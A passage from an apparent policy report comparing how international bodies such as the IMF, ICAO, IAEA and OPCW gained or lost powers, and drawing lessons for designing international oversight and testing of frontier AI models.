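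Besides ratifying earlier practice, the amendment made consultations that had been voluntary for many members part of a binding obligation. It also replaced the old rules on par values with new text, which is displacement. Conversion had made the amendment easier, because by 1978 the IMF had 17 years of experience in reviewing countries that had no duty to consult it, and members could see what they were agreeing to.

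The new power was weaker than the phrase "firm surveillance" suggests. In 1977 the Board adopted a decision on how to apply it, which listed developments that might call for discussion with a member. Only one of these, prolonged one-way intervention in the currency market, could be measured from data, and members did not have to share the data. By 1985 many people considered surveillance deficient, largely because the IMF had been unable to do anything about very large swings in the major currencies. The IMF had the right to review every member, including the richest, but it had little influence over those that did not need its money.

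Later Boards and managers added subjects to these reviews through interpretation. In 1991 the managing director proposed assigning two or three economists to environmental questions and decided to give the change "only minimal publicity". At a retreat in 1996, most of the IMF's directors at first thought that corruption in member countries was outside the mandate. By the end they broadly agreed that it affected the economy and that the IMF therefore had a role in reducing it. This argument widened the mandate by connecting a new subject to an accepted one, and it is hard to say where such reasoning should stop.

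#### From loans to crisis lending

The IMF's lending changed in a similar way. At Bretton Woods the British wanted members to receive loans almost automatically, but the Americans wanted a board to approve each one. The treaty provided for lending "under adequate safeguards" and left the Executive Board to interpret that phrase. In 1947 the Board decided that it could postpone or reject a request, or accept it with conditions.

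In 1952 the Board introduced stand-by arrangements, under which a country can draw money over a period if it keeps to agreed policies. Peru accepted the first policy conditions in 1954. The conditions became stricter and more common, though not for every country. When the United Kingdom obtained a large arrangement in 1967 without the usual reviews, directors from developing countries said pointedly that they hoped the IMF would show the same confidence in their countries. The Board adopted general guidelines the next year, and an amendment that took effect in 1969 added to the treaty the principle of lending under such policies.

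The IMF extended the same power during the debt crisis of 1982. De Larosière, by then its managing director, told commercial banks that he would recommend loans to Argentina and Mexico only if the banks committed to lending more. The IMF had no authority over private banks, but it controlled loans that the banks' debtors needed. After Mexico's next crisis, at the end of 1994, the IMF lent to help cover a domestic budget shortfall, provided that the loan also helped with the country's external payments. A 1946 decision had implicitly prohibited loans for budget deficits. The IMF never repealed it, but seems to have read it much more liberally.

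The number of conditions grew through the 1990s, and protests followed. Borrowers and outside critics eventually forced a partial retreat in 2002, when new guidelines required the staff to apply conditions sparingly.

The lending case is a poor precedent for AI, because no international body has anything that developers need as badly as a country in crisis needs foreign currency. The voluntary consultations of 1961 are a better precedent. They began with countries that had little to fear from a review, required little of them, and produced information that both sides wanted. An AI body could likewise start by offering confidential reviews to willing governments or developers.

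### Capital controls and the power of the staff

The IMF's members also have an explicit right to control movements of capital, such as foreign loans and investment. The founders put this right in Article VI because they thought speculative flows had done great damage between the wars. In 1956 the Executive Board confirmed that members could use such controls for any reason, without the IMF's approval, as long as they did not restrict payments for ordinary trade.

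Chwieroth (2010), in *Capital ideas*, observes that these formal rules have not changed significantly since 1945, yet the IMF's staff came to regard capital controls as heresy in the 1980s and 1990s. Chwieroth (2008), in *Normative change from within*, found that the staff began to encourage liberalization in the mid-1980s without active encouragement from the IMF's management or member states. This contradicts the common explanation that Wall Street and the US Treasury pushed the IMF toward liberalization. He attributes the change largely to whom the IMF recruited, how the staff adapted, and what they learned from experience. Staff then argued among themselves about whether countries should remove controls gradually or all at once.

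The Executive Board issued its first operational guidance on the subject in July 1995, about ten years after the staff had begun. Management then tried to have the treaty amended to match. The amendment would have made liberalizing capital flows one of the IMF's purposes and given the IMF jurisdiction over restrictions on them. A committee of governors called for a draft in September 1997, but the East Asian financial crisis was already spreading and beginning to expose the risks of liberalization. Many developing countries were wary, some influential members of the US Congress objected, and by the spring of 1999 the amendment no longer had enough support.

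Members had therefore ratified one of the IMF's conversions in 1978 and declined to ratify another in the 1990s, but staff did not immediately bring their advice back into line with the IMF's legal text. Ostry writes in *The IMF's Journey on Capital Controls* that since the 1990s the IMF has seemed far more supportive of open capital accounts than its legal framework is.

The IMF later became more accepting of capital controls under a policy it launched in 2012 and updated in 2022, as Breen recounts. Chwieroth (2014), in *Controlling capital*, classifies this change as layering because officials added a new acceptance of controls to an older emphasis on their harmful effects. According to Stiglitz and Ostry (2022), some countries agreed with the policy's content but opposed it because they thought it went beyond the treaty and feared that a future Board might use it to restrict them.

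Chwieroth's findings come from one organization, whose members allowed its staff considerable discretion. They still suggest that if the rules of any body that tests AI models leave open which dangers matter, the people it hires will largely decide. A government that wants to influence that decision may achieve more through appointments than through votes.

### The AI safety institutes and their network

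Something similar to conversion has already happened among the government institutes that test AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the first international AI safety summit, and several other governments followed. The institutes had technical staff but no legal power to require developers to cooperate. The American institute, for example, gained access to models through voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

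Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to work towards cooperation on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in San Francisco on 21 November, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) describes the members as technical organizations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce them.

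#### New names in 2025

Both founding institutes soon got new names and priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and focused it on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, and asked it to assess foreign AI systems and help guard against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome for American companies.

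Both governments could do this by announcement because no statute fixed either institute's purpose. Both also kept the ability to test models. The British change narrowed the range of risks the institute covered but kept the most severe ones. The American change went further, because an institute founded to make AI safer was now also supposed to help resist some attempts to regulate it.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The most visible change was the removal of the word "safety", which the trade publication MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents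 the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. It also links public trust to AI adoption, new jobs and business opportunities, whereas the 2024 mission statement was mainly about risk.

In substance, this was closer to conversion, because the same ten members kept their expertise and voluntary arrangement and used them for a somewhat different end. By a strict definition, it was partly displacement, because a new name and a new statement of purpose are new text.

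#### The network's work in 2026

In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, and bring out a model's full abilities. These choices matter because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The guidance builds on work by NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

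Individual members also published on harder questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, not just the model inside it. Canada's argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first who will use a test, for what decision, and which results would change the next step. The network plans to focus particularly on AI agents in its further guidance.

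#### Towards oversight or away from it?

The network had no oversight powers before its name changed in 2025, and the four checks for real oversight give much the same result after the change. The network's mission and guidance do not oblige developers to give it information. Its members test models only with the developer's cooperation, unless national law provides otherwise. The December 2025 announcement named a coordinator but no independent budget or staff, and the network cannot impose consequences based on what its members find.

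The network's technical work has moved in a useful direction. If a government made independent testing compulsory, evaluators would need the kind of guidance the network has written, and results from different countries would be easier to compare. A narrower technical purpose may also have made it easier for the United States to stay in, though this is only a guess. Without the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, a testing network would be much less useful.

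The network's stated purpose has moved away from oversight. When that purpose was to reduce risk, the network could have been expected to say eventually what should happen when a model fails a test, but now that it exists to improve measurement, it can leave that to others. The French institute's advice shows the limits of this role, because the network makes no decisions of its own that a test result could change. It has become a better source of methods but is less likely to become an overseer, and the loss seems larger than the gain as long as no other international body is ready to act on the results.

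### Opponents can convert a power too

Conversion attracts reformers because it does not require winning a vote on a new text, but people who want to weaken a function can use it for the same reason. Mahoney and Thelen note that those whom an institution disadvantages may be unable to destroy it but can still exploit its ambiguities. Hacker and colleagues' example of the Sherman Act being used against unions fits this description.

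A clause can also be converted more than once. The commerce clause of the American Constitution had supported labour and civil rights, but Mahoney and Thelen note that from the 1990s the Supreme Court under William Rehnquist used it to limit what Congress could legislate.

Anyone who designs an AI body therefore has to choose how broadly to word its mandate. Broad wording would let the staff respond to dangers nobody has foreseen, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did when it reinterpreted nuclear safeguards to cover undeclared activity. But it would also let a new government or director turn the staff to other work. Precise wording protects a function from opponents but also prevents supporters from extending it.

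As a partial solution, the members could specify when evaluators receive access to a model, who pays them and that they may publish their findings, while leaving open which dangers they test for. A government could then still redirect the evaluators from one risk to another, as the United Kingdom did, but it could not quietly end their access. If a useful practice develops under the broader terms, its supporters should try to have it written down while most members still approve of it.

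## Drift: how a mandate loses its effect while its text stays the same

Drift usually weakens an international body, and it can happen without a new rule or a new reading of an old one. It matters for frontier AI because a rule about AI models can go out of date within months, while states often need years to agree on a new one.

### How a rule drifts

Drift typically begins when circumstances change and a rule starts to cover less of the problem it addresses. Someone proposes an update, but a member with a veto blocks it or the members never act on it. The rule stays in force while its effect shrinks.

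Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, explain why opponents of a rule often prefer drift to repeal. In American politics, blocking a change is far easier than passing one, and the public can seldom trace the result to anyone. Drift is also slow, so the damage may be large before many people notice.

Hacker gives an example from American health insurance. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act to regulate pensions and other workplace benefits. Under a little-noticed clause, states could not regulate health plans that employers financed directly. At the time, insurers ran most health plans and pooled the medical risks of many firms. When states later tried to extend coverage to the uninsured, companies rushed to set up their own plans, which avoided state rules and shared less risk with other firms. Employers then only had to stop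 Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

In this case the companies themselves changed the circumstances by moving their activities to where the states' rules did not apply. AI developers could do the same. If compulsory tests before release were expensive or embarrassing, a developer would have a reason to release less and do more of its work with internal models, which the tests would not cover.

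An observer can detect drift in a rule by comparing what the rule covers with the size of the problem. Hanrieder's "organizational drift", in which powerful members take their money and business elsewhere, leaves different evidence. It can be detected by comparing the organization's budget and workload with everything that states spend and decide in the same field.

### People outside the refugee definition

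The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. Betts argues in *State fragility, refugee status and 'survival migration'* that this definition fits fewer of the people who now need protection. Since the Cold War, the number of repressive states has fallen and the number of fragile ones has risen, so more people flee governments that cannot protect them and fewer flee persecution by their governments.

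An estimated two million Zimbabweans entered South Africa between 2000 and 2010, while their country's economy and politics were collapsing. Only a tiny minority had faced persecution as individuals, so most fell outside the definition of a refugee. Neighbouring countries detained and deported hundreds of thousands.

This did not require anyone to veto an update. A wider definition would oblige governments to admit more people, so few governments have an interest in proposing one. Supporters of refugees also have reason to leave the text alone, because governments could use a new negotiation to narrow the definition. African states adopted a broader definition in a 1969 regional convention, which covers people fleeing "events seriously disturbing public order", but Betts describes its use as patchy.

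The effect of the unchanged rule also depends on who applies it. Kenya treated all Somalis as refugees, even during much of the famine and drought of 2011, whereas Angola deported hundreds of thousands of Congolese, often brutally. Kenya's approach was close to conversion because it applied an old category more widely. A rule can therefore drift in one country while officials in another adapt its use to new circumstances.

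The size of the gap is hard to measure. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, counted 28.5 million refugees under its mandate at the end of 2025 and, separately, 7.2 million "other people in need of international protection" (*Global Trends*, 2026). Some people in the second group might qualify as refugees under the 1951 definition if a government examined their claims, so the figure doesn't measure how many people fall outside that definition. It does show that the agency needs another category to describe the people it deals with.

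States have been more generous towards people who flee within their own country. Betts notes that since the late 1990s states have developed a framework that protects these people even if they have not been persecuted. A likely reason is that the framework obliges no other state to let them in. Similarly, states may agree to a broad definition of dangerous AI in a declaration but insist on a narrow one in any rule that gives inspectors access to their companies.

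### UNESCO and the WHO: members that took their money elsewhere

In the 1970s, developing countries used their votes at UNESCO to press for a New World Information and Communication Order. They objected that a few Western news agencies dominated the world's news, including news about their own countries. Western governments and media companies feared the plan would justify state control of the press.

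The developing countries had the votes, but the United States paid about a quarter of UNESCO's regular budget. According to Hanrieder, the United States and the United Kingdom withheld contributions and then left. The United States left at the end of 1984, also citing poor management, and the United Kingdom left a year later. The United Kingdom returned only in 1997 and the United States only in 2003, even though UNESCO had largely abandoned the information order by the end of the 1980s.

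At the WHO, the dispute was over the model list of essential medicines, first published in 1977 to help poorer countries decide which medicines to buy with limited money. Drug companies, many of them American, opposed the list. The United States withheld its contribution in 1985, partly in protest, but stayed in the WHO.

American pressure held the WHO's regular budget to zero real growth, which let it rise with prices but no faster. Hanrieder describes this as a constant decline in contributions, but the WHO's purchasing power would have stayed about the same. Its weight in global health declined, however. International aid for health grew from under $6 billion a year in 1990 to more than $20 billion in 2007, after inflation, so a budget that only kept pace with prices would have fallen to less than a third of its former share. Much of the new money went through the World Bank and public-private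 partnerships, where donors had more control. Donors also gave more to the WHO itself for purposes they chose, as they had for its programme on human reproduction.

If a majority of a frontier AI oversight body's members voted for compulsory testing over American objections, the body could lose American funding and access to American developers' models. Other members might cover the missing contribution, but they could not replace the models.

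### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI has already lost its place in this way, though no large member quit in protest. It grew out of a proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The United States declined to join at first but did so in 2020, partly to influence the design and to build a coalition that would isolate China. The partnership began that year with 15 members and a secretariat at the OECD.

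Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) traces the difficulties of the Global Partnership on AI to its structure, money and purpose. Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, oversaw all the substantive work, so the other members felt that Canada and France were in control. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The centres also belonged to national governments, which made it hard for other governments to fund them. Funding was therefore uncertain and staff changed often.

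The members and the experts also disagreed about what the partnership was for. The experts had joined expecting to recommend policies. Several governments, including the American one, insisted that policy was their job and that the partnership should produce practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD produced a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, and started a project to track AI incidents. Experts who wanted their work to have an effect increasingly took it to the OECD. In July 2024 the OECD announced that the partnership would merge with its own work on AI.

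This is only partly a case of drift, because the flaws were present from the start. It resembles organizational drift in that the work moved to another body while the partnership kept its members and name. Membership had nearly doubled, from 15 to 29, so growth in membership is poor evidence that a body is gaining influence.

Brookings estimates that a new international body that analyses policy needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25 million to $35 million in all. A body that tested frontier models would need much more, so it would be more exposed if a donor changed its mind.

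### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as landmines and blinding lasers. None deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In talks on these weapons, some states proposed updates and others blocked them. The general laws of war still apply, but as armies develop autonomous weapons, the protocols cover a smaller part of what happens in combat.

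The treaty's members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*. If all 98 were members of the treaty, they would have been well over the 86 that make a two-thirds majority.

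Under the consensus rule, that majority could not decide anything. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russian objections to procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. On 21 November the members agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether these would be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

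That seems fair. The members had talked since 2013 without committing to develop rules, and now they have a deadline. But any of them can still block the result in 2028, by which time the talks will have lasted 15 years. The case also fits Mahoney and Thelen's expectation that drift occurs where vetoes are strong and rules are vague, since general law leaves it unclear how much human control an attack requires.

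### Why fixed technical thresholds age quickly

Rules on frontier AI must specify which models they cover. A common criterion is the amount of computing used to train a model, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A fixed number of this kind goes out of date in two ways at once. Developers find more efficient methods, so a given ability takes less computing each year. They also spend more, so the largest models use more computing each year. Suppose a rule covers every model trained with more than 100 units of computing, because that is what it currently takes to build a model that can break into well-defended networks. Suppose also that the computing needed for this ability halves every eight months, and that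 the largest training run starts at 200 units and grows fourfold each year.

| Time since the rule took effect | Computing needed for the dangerous ability | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 200 |
| One year | 35 | 800 |
| Two years | 12.5 | 3,200 |

After two years, a developer can build the dangerous model with an eighth of the computing that would bring it under the rule. The rule also covers many models that are nowhere near the frontier, since the largest run is 32 times the threshold. These two problems call for opposite changes, which makes the rule difficult to update. The threshold has to fall from 100 to 12.5 to catch a particular danger, but rise into the thousands to cover only the few most capable models. Members with different aims could each propose a sensible update and block the other's.

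Treaties also change too slowly. The 1963 amendments to the UN Charter entered into force about 20 months after the General Assembly adopted them. In the example, the computing needed for the dangerous ability would fall by more than four fifths in that time.

A threshold based on test results measures danger more directly than one based on training compute, but it also becomes outdated. Once most new models pass a test of hacking ability, the test no longer separates the worrying models from the rest. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without changing its training compute, by letting it work longer on each task or by running many copies together.

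A fixed computing threshold in a treaty that requires consensus meets all three conditions for drift that Hacker and colleagues named. New technology alters the threshold's effect within months, nothing in its design prompts an update, and any member can block one.

### Can drift ever give a body a new function?

Drift cannot give a body a power its rules do not already contain. At most, it can make an existing power more important, which outsiders may see as a new function.

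Galvin and Hacker call drift "expansionary" when a policy's effect grows, and they count American welfare and disability insurance among their examples. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an international example. It requires each state to authorize and continually supervise what its private companies do in space. Governments carried out nearly all space activity at the time, so this duty applied to very little. Companies now launch most of the world's satellites, and states license a large industry on the basis of the same sentence.

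Something similar could happen at the ITU. Its resolution on AI is limited to telecommunications, but if operators let agents built on frontier models run their networks, the same text will cover many more uses of those models. The ITU would then have good reason to discuss and set standards for frontier AI. It would still have no right to test a model or demand a company's records, because it has no such right over telecommunications companies today.

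Drift could therefore produce real oversight only if a body already had a strong but little-used power of inspection or reporting, and frontier AI moved into the field that power covers. No AI forum discussed so far has such a power. Old treaties are worth reading carefully in case one grants it, but it would be unwise to rely on this route.

#### When failure sends states to another route

Drift can also lead to a new function indirectly, if a rule fails so visibly that states try something else. Galvin and Hacker found that groups harmed by drift usually look for institutions where their opponents cannot block them. These groups have to settle for second-best solutions because they must work around the old rule, which is still in place.

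In 1996, members of the convention that now deals with autonomous weapons tightened its rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate one outside the convention, and in December 1997 they signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a similar step on autonomous weapons. However, states that object to a treaty made this way can stay out of it, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine treaty. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

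The IMF fared better after fixed exchange rates collapsed, because the large economies shared an interest in legalising what they were already doing. The resulting amendment bound every member, including those that had wanted different rules.

A visible failure does not guarantee reform, however. Of the four American policies that Galvin and Hacker studied, health care and welfare eventually underwent major legislative reform, while labour law and disability insurance did not. They chose the cases to include both outcomes, so the even split does not show how likely reform is. For frontier AI, the visible failure might be an accident or attack that kills people, so nobody should let a rule lose its effect in the hope of getting a better one.

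### Warning signs and safeguards

Someone has to measure drift because it leaves the text unchanged. These signs come from the cases above, and an AI body could track each with a number.

| Warning sign | What an AI body could count |
|---|---|
| The rule covers a shrinking part of the problem | Share of serious incidents that involve models under the rule |
| Staff do not keep pace with the work | Evaluators per new frontier model |
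| Those it regulates move outside its scope | Capable models that developers use only internally |
| Members keep proposing the same update | Years since the first proposal |
| Money and experts go to other bodies | Share of the budget that donors control, and staff departures |

The figures on internal models would be hard to collect because developers would have to supply them. A body that cannot get them should at least say so in its yearly report.

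The simplest safeguard is a review date. It ensures members discuss an ageing rule, but they may still fail to change it. The Geneva meeting in November was a review conference, and a few members could still weaken its outcome.

A review is more effective if the rules also specify what happens when members cannot agree. Shipping provides a good model. Between 1966 and 1973, states adopted several amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none took effect because too few governments formally accepted them. The 1974 convention reversed the default. Most technical amendments now take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

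In the invented dam safety body, 25 of the 60 members could vote down every update to the definition of a "large dam". If updates took effect unless 40 members rejected them, the same 25 states would need 15 more votes to block one. For AI, states would probably insist that countries with large developers get an extra right to object, like the one the shipping rule gives countries with large fleets. That would restore part of the American and Chinese veto, but the two countries would at least have to use it openly and by a deadline.

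A technical committee could propose the updates. The AI Act already does something similar by letting the European Commission change the computing threshold without a new law. The members of an international body could set the rule's purpose and limits in the treaty, for example by requiring it to cover any model able to help with a serious cyberattack, and let the committee decide which tests and figures identify such models. The committee would then have considerable discretion, which opponents could convert to their own use by appointing committee members who never find a model dangerous enough. Requiring the committee to publish its reasons would make this harder to hide.

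A formula can keep some rules up to date without a committee. Galvin and Hacker give the example of benefits that rise automatically with inflation. An AI rule could similarly cover the ten most capable models at any time, which would keep its scope at the frontier without a vote. But a dangerous model would drop off the list once ten more capable ones appeared, even though it would be no less dangerous. The body would need a second rule to cover models with dangerous abilities, whatever their rank.

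Funding can follow a formula as well. Contributions that every member owes are more reliable than donations, but the United States withheld its share at the WHO. Fees from developers would be harder to withhold if governments collected them as a condition of selling a model in their markets. The fees should rise with the number and complexity of the models to be tested, because a fixed sum would leave the body with the same number of evaluators each year and more models to examine.

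## Four bodies that gained powers to inspect or review states

Few international bodies can check what a government tells them. Four that can, in aviation, nuclear energy, chemical weapons and finance, gained all or an important part of this ability years after they began work. Their members added programmes, teams and protocols alongside the old rules (layering), and in the nuclear and chemical weapons cases they also put existing powers to a new use (conversion). None of the four gained the ability through drift, and none had to amend a founding treaty.

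### Aviation: compulsory audits by resolution

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. Each member state supervises its own pilots and airlines under those standards. For about fifty years ICAO had no regular way to find out how well states did this.

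Pilots trained in one country and aircraft certified there fly all over the world, so other states had good reason to want to know how well that country supervised aviation. ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004) concludes that every state has a "vested interest" in the others' supervision.

Accidents became more frequent in the late 1980s and the 1990s. In 1992 ICAO's Assembly, in which every member has a vote, passed a resolution noting that some states might have difficulty with safety oversight. It asked members to help one another but gave ICAO no power to check their oversight. That year the US Federal Aviation Administration began to assess foreign regulators itself, and airlines from a country that failed could not add flights to the United States. The European Commission later set up its own programme for inspecting foreign aircraft. Other countries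 resented both programmes, according to the trade site FlightGlobal, and a Commission official said, "Instead of us being the bad guys, Icao will take that role."

ICAO's assessments of states were voluntary at first. A British minister told Parliament that the United Kingdom was among the states that pressed ICAO to set them up in 1995 (Hansard 1998). The assessments began in 1996. By October 1998, 85 states had requested one and ICAO had completed 70.

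At a conference in November 1997, aviation officials from 145 member states backed a compulsory audit scheme but would not support an ICAO blacklist. The Assembly endorsed the scheme in Resolution A32-11 at a session that ended on 2 October 1998. Warwick reports in Flight International that the session adopted every resolution by consensus. The first three years of audits would cost $5 million. The audits began in January 1999, about six years after the 1992 resolution and three years after the first voluntary assessments.

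The audits were compulsory only in a limited sense. ICAO's press release announcing the decision (1998) calls them "mandatory", but adds that each one requires the audited state's consent and a memorandum of understanding, out of respect for sovereignty. Flight International later reported that a few states refused on those grounds. The new scheme changed the consequences of refusing, because ICAO could now publish results after six months, and a government that would not let auditors in had to expect questions from every country its airlines flew to.

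#### What the auditors do and what they have found

A state first completes a questionnaire and checklists on how it applies the standards. ICAO's auditors compare the answers with the state's laws and manuals, then visit to see whether it has enough trained inspectors and whether anyone corrects the faults those inspectors find. The state must answer each of the auditors' findings with a plan, and ICAO later checks whether it carried the plan out. If the auditors conclude that a state cannot properly supervise its airlines, ICAO issues a "significant safety concern", which other states can use when deciding whether to admit those airlines.

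The programme at first covered licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. From 2005 it covered all of ICAO's safety standards, and in 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to put results on ICAO's public website, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. By the end of 2024 auditors had examined 187 of the 193 members, though they reviewed only documents for Afghanistan and Iraq. The six members never audited were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. ICAO also audits powerful states, including China and the United States in 2024.

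These figures come from a report to the Assembly by ICAO (2025), which also puts states' average score for implementing the required safety oversight at 67.71 per cent. The average rose to 69 per cent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The report to the Assembly notes that fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 despite heavier traffic, but it attributes this to several initiatives, including the audits. Nobody has separated the audits' effect from that of better aircraft and training.

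The programme is cheap. For 2005 to 2007, ICAO planned to audit 32 states a year on a total budget of $8.6 million, or about $90,000 per audit. It kept costs down by borrowing experts from member states, as it still does. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) lists 114 auditors and warns that retirements and a frozen budget threaten the work.

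ICAO's audits have already slowed. In 2004 it wanted to visit every state at least once in six years. From 2022 to 2024 it completed 36 full audits, and at that rate a round of all 193 members would take 16 years. The comparison is a little unfair because ICAO now picks states by risk and uses smaller checks between audits, but a state's published score can be very old. ICAO's newsletter *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 activities and 7 postponements in 2025, and says that ICAO is considering a time limit on old results.

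States have learned to delay audits, so the current audit manual allows ICAO to respond to a postponement with a compulsory request for information and, if necessary, a significant safety concern. But ICAO still cannot ground an airline or make a government act on a finding. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained open in six states, including Russia, and one dated from 2018.

A parallel programme for aviation security suggests how the safety audits might have worked with less publicity. ICAO's Assembly took up the proposal in October 2001, a few weeks after the 11 September attacks, and modelled it on the safety audits (FlightGlobal). The programme began in 2002. ICAO shows serious security concerns only to states, on a secure website, because terrorists could use them. Between 2022 and 2024, states asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the security audits, and 24 concerns were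 still open at the end of that period.

### Nuclear safeguards: old authority first, then a protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has had inspectors for most of its existence. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons sign a "comprehensive safeguards agreement" and declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors verify that nobody has diverted the material to make weapons. For two decades they did this mainly by checking the accounts of nuclear material at sites the states had declared.

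After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting. Iraq's declarations were accurate about what they covered but omitted the programme. Concern grew when the IAEA soon had difficulty verifying North Korea's declaration as well.

The agreements already covered "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, so from 1992 the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors affirmed that inspectors should check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. It also reaffirmed the IAEA's right to request special inspections of undeclared places. The IAEA requested one in North Korea in February 1993, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. The new interpretation had strengthened the IAEA's right to request inspections but did not enable it to carry them out when a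 state refused.

#### Sorting the measures into two parts

In December 1993 the IAEA's secretariat proposed "Programme 93+2", a two-year study of how to detect undeclared activities. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) describes how, in June 1995, the secretariat divided its proposals according to whether it thought the IAEA already had the legal authority to carry them out, a decision that distinguishes this case from the others.

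| Part 1: existing authority | Part 2: new authority needed |
|---|---|
| Environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited | Information about every stage of a state's nuclear industry, from mines to waste |
| Earlier information on the design of new plants | Access to those places, including ones without nuclear material |
| More unannounced inspections | |
| Questions about closed or unfinished plants | |

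The Board "took note" of the plan without voting on Part 1, on the understanding that the secretariat would consult members about their concerns. This was conversion with the members' acquiescence, four years after the discoveries in Iraq.

Environmental sampling let IAEA inspectors learn more from plants they already had the right to enter. An inspector wipes a surface in the plant with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the proportions of uranium isotopes in the dust. If a plant has declared only fuel for power stations and the dust contains highly enriched uranium, the declaration is probably false. By September 1996 the IAEA expected to have trained about 100 inspectors in the technique and to have a special laboratory in full operation.

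Cooperation was slower than the legal argument implied. The IAEA sent a questionnaire on accounting for nuclear material to 59 states and two regional organizations, and had received 25 replies by the end of July 1996.

Part 2 took longer because states had to agree to it in writing. The secretariat presented a first draft in December 1995 and a second in early 1996. In June the Board set up a drafting committee, and 61 states attended its first meetings in July. States argued about how to balance the IAEA's need for information and access against their own constitutional limits and secrets. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and Australia was the first state to sign one, on 23 September, according to Rames, then a lawyer at the IAEA.

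The protocol is a layer, because the older agreement stays in force beneath it. It is also optional. Coverage grew from no states in 1997 to more than 140, partly because some sellers of nuclear goods, such as Australia with its uranium, made a protocol a condition of sale. But a state with something to hide can decline or withdraw its cooperation. Iran signed a protocol in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021. The five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. The IAEA cannot punish violations, only report them to the UN Security Council, where those same five states have vetoes.

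The split let inspectors begin taking samples while diplomats were still arguing about the protocol. But by asking for new authority to visit mines, the secretariat in effect conceded that it had no such authority, and it would have found it hard to claim otherwise if the negotiations had failed.

### Chemical weapons: a contested vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. From the start, its Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could inspect declared plants, oversee the destruction of stockpiles and investigate alleged uses of chemical weapons. It had no established power to name who had used them.

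In 2015 the Security Council gave that task, for attacks in Syria, to a new joint team of the UN and the OPCW. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) recounts how other countries then looked for a way to continue the work elsewhere. In March 2018 a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, gave the British government a further reason to act.

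No OPCW member has a veto. The United Kingdom and 11 other countries requested a special session in a letter of 29 May, and more than 64 countries supported the request, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). No member had obtained such a session since 2002, according to the British government's account in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). Thirty other countries co-sponsored the British draft.

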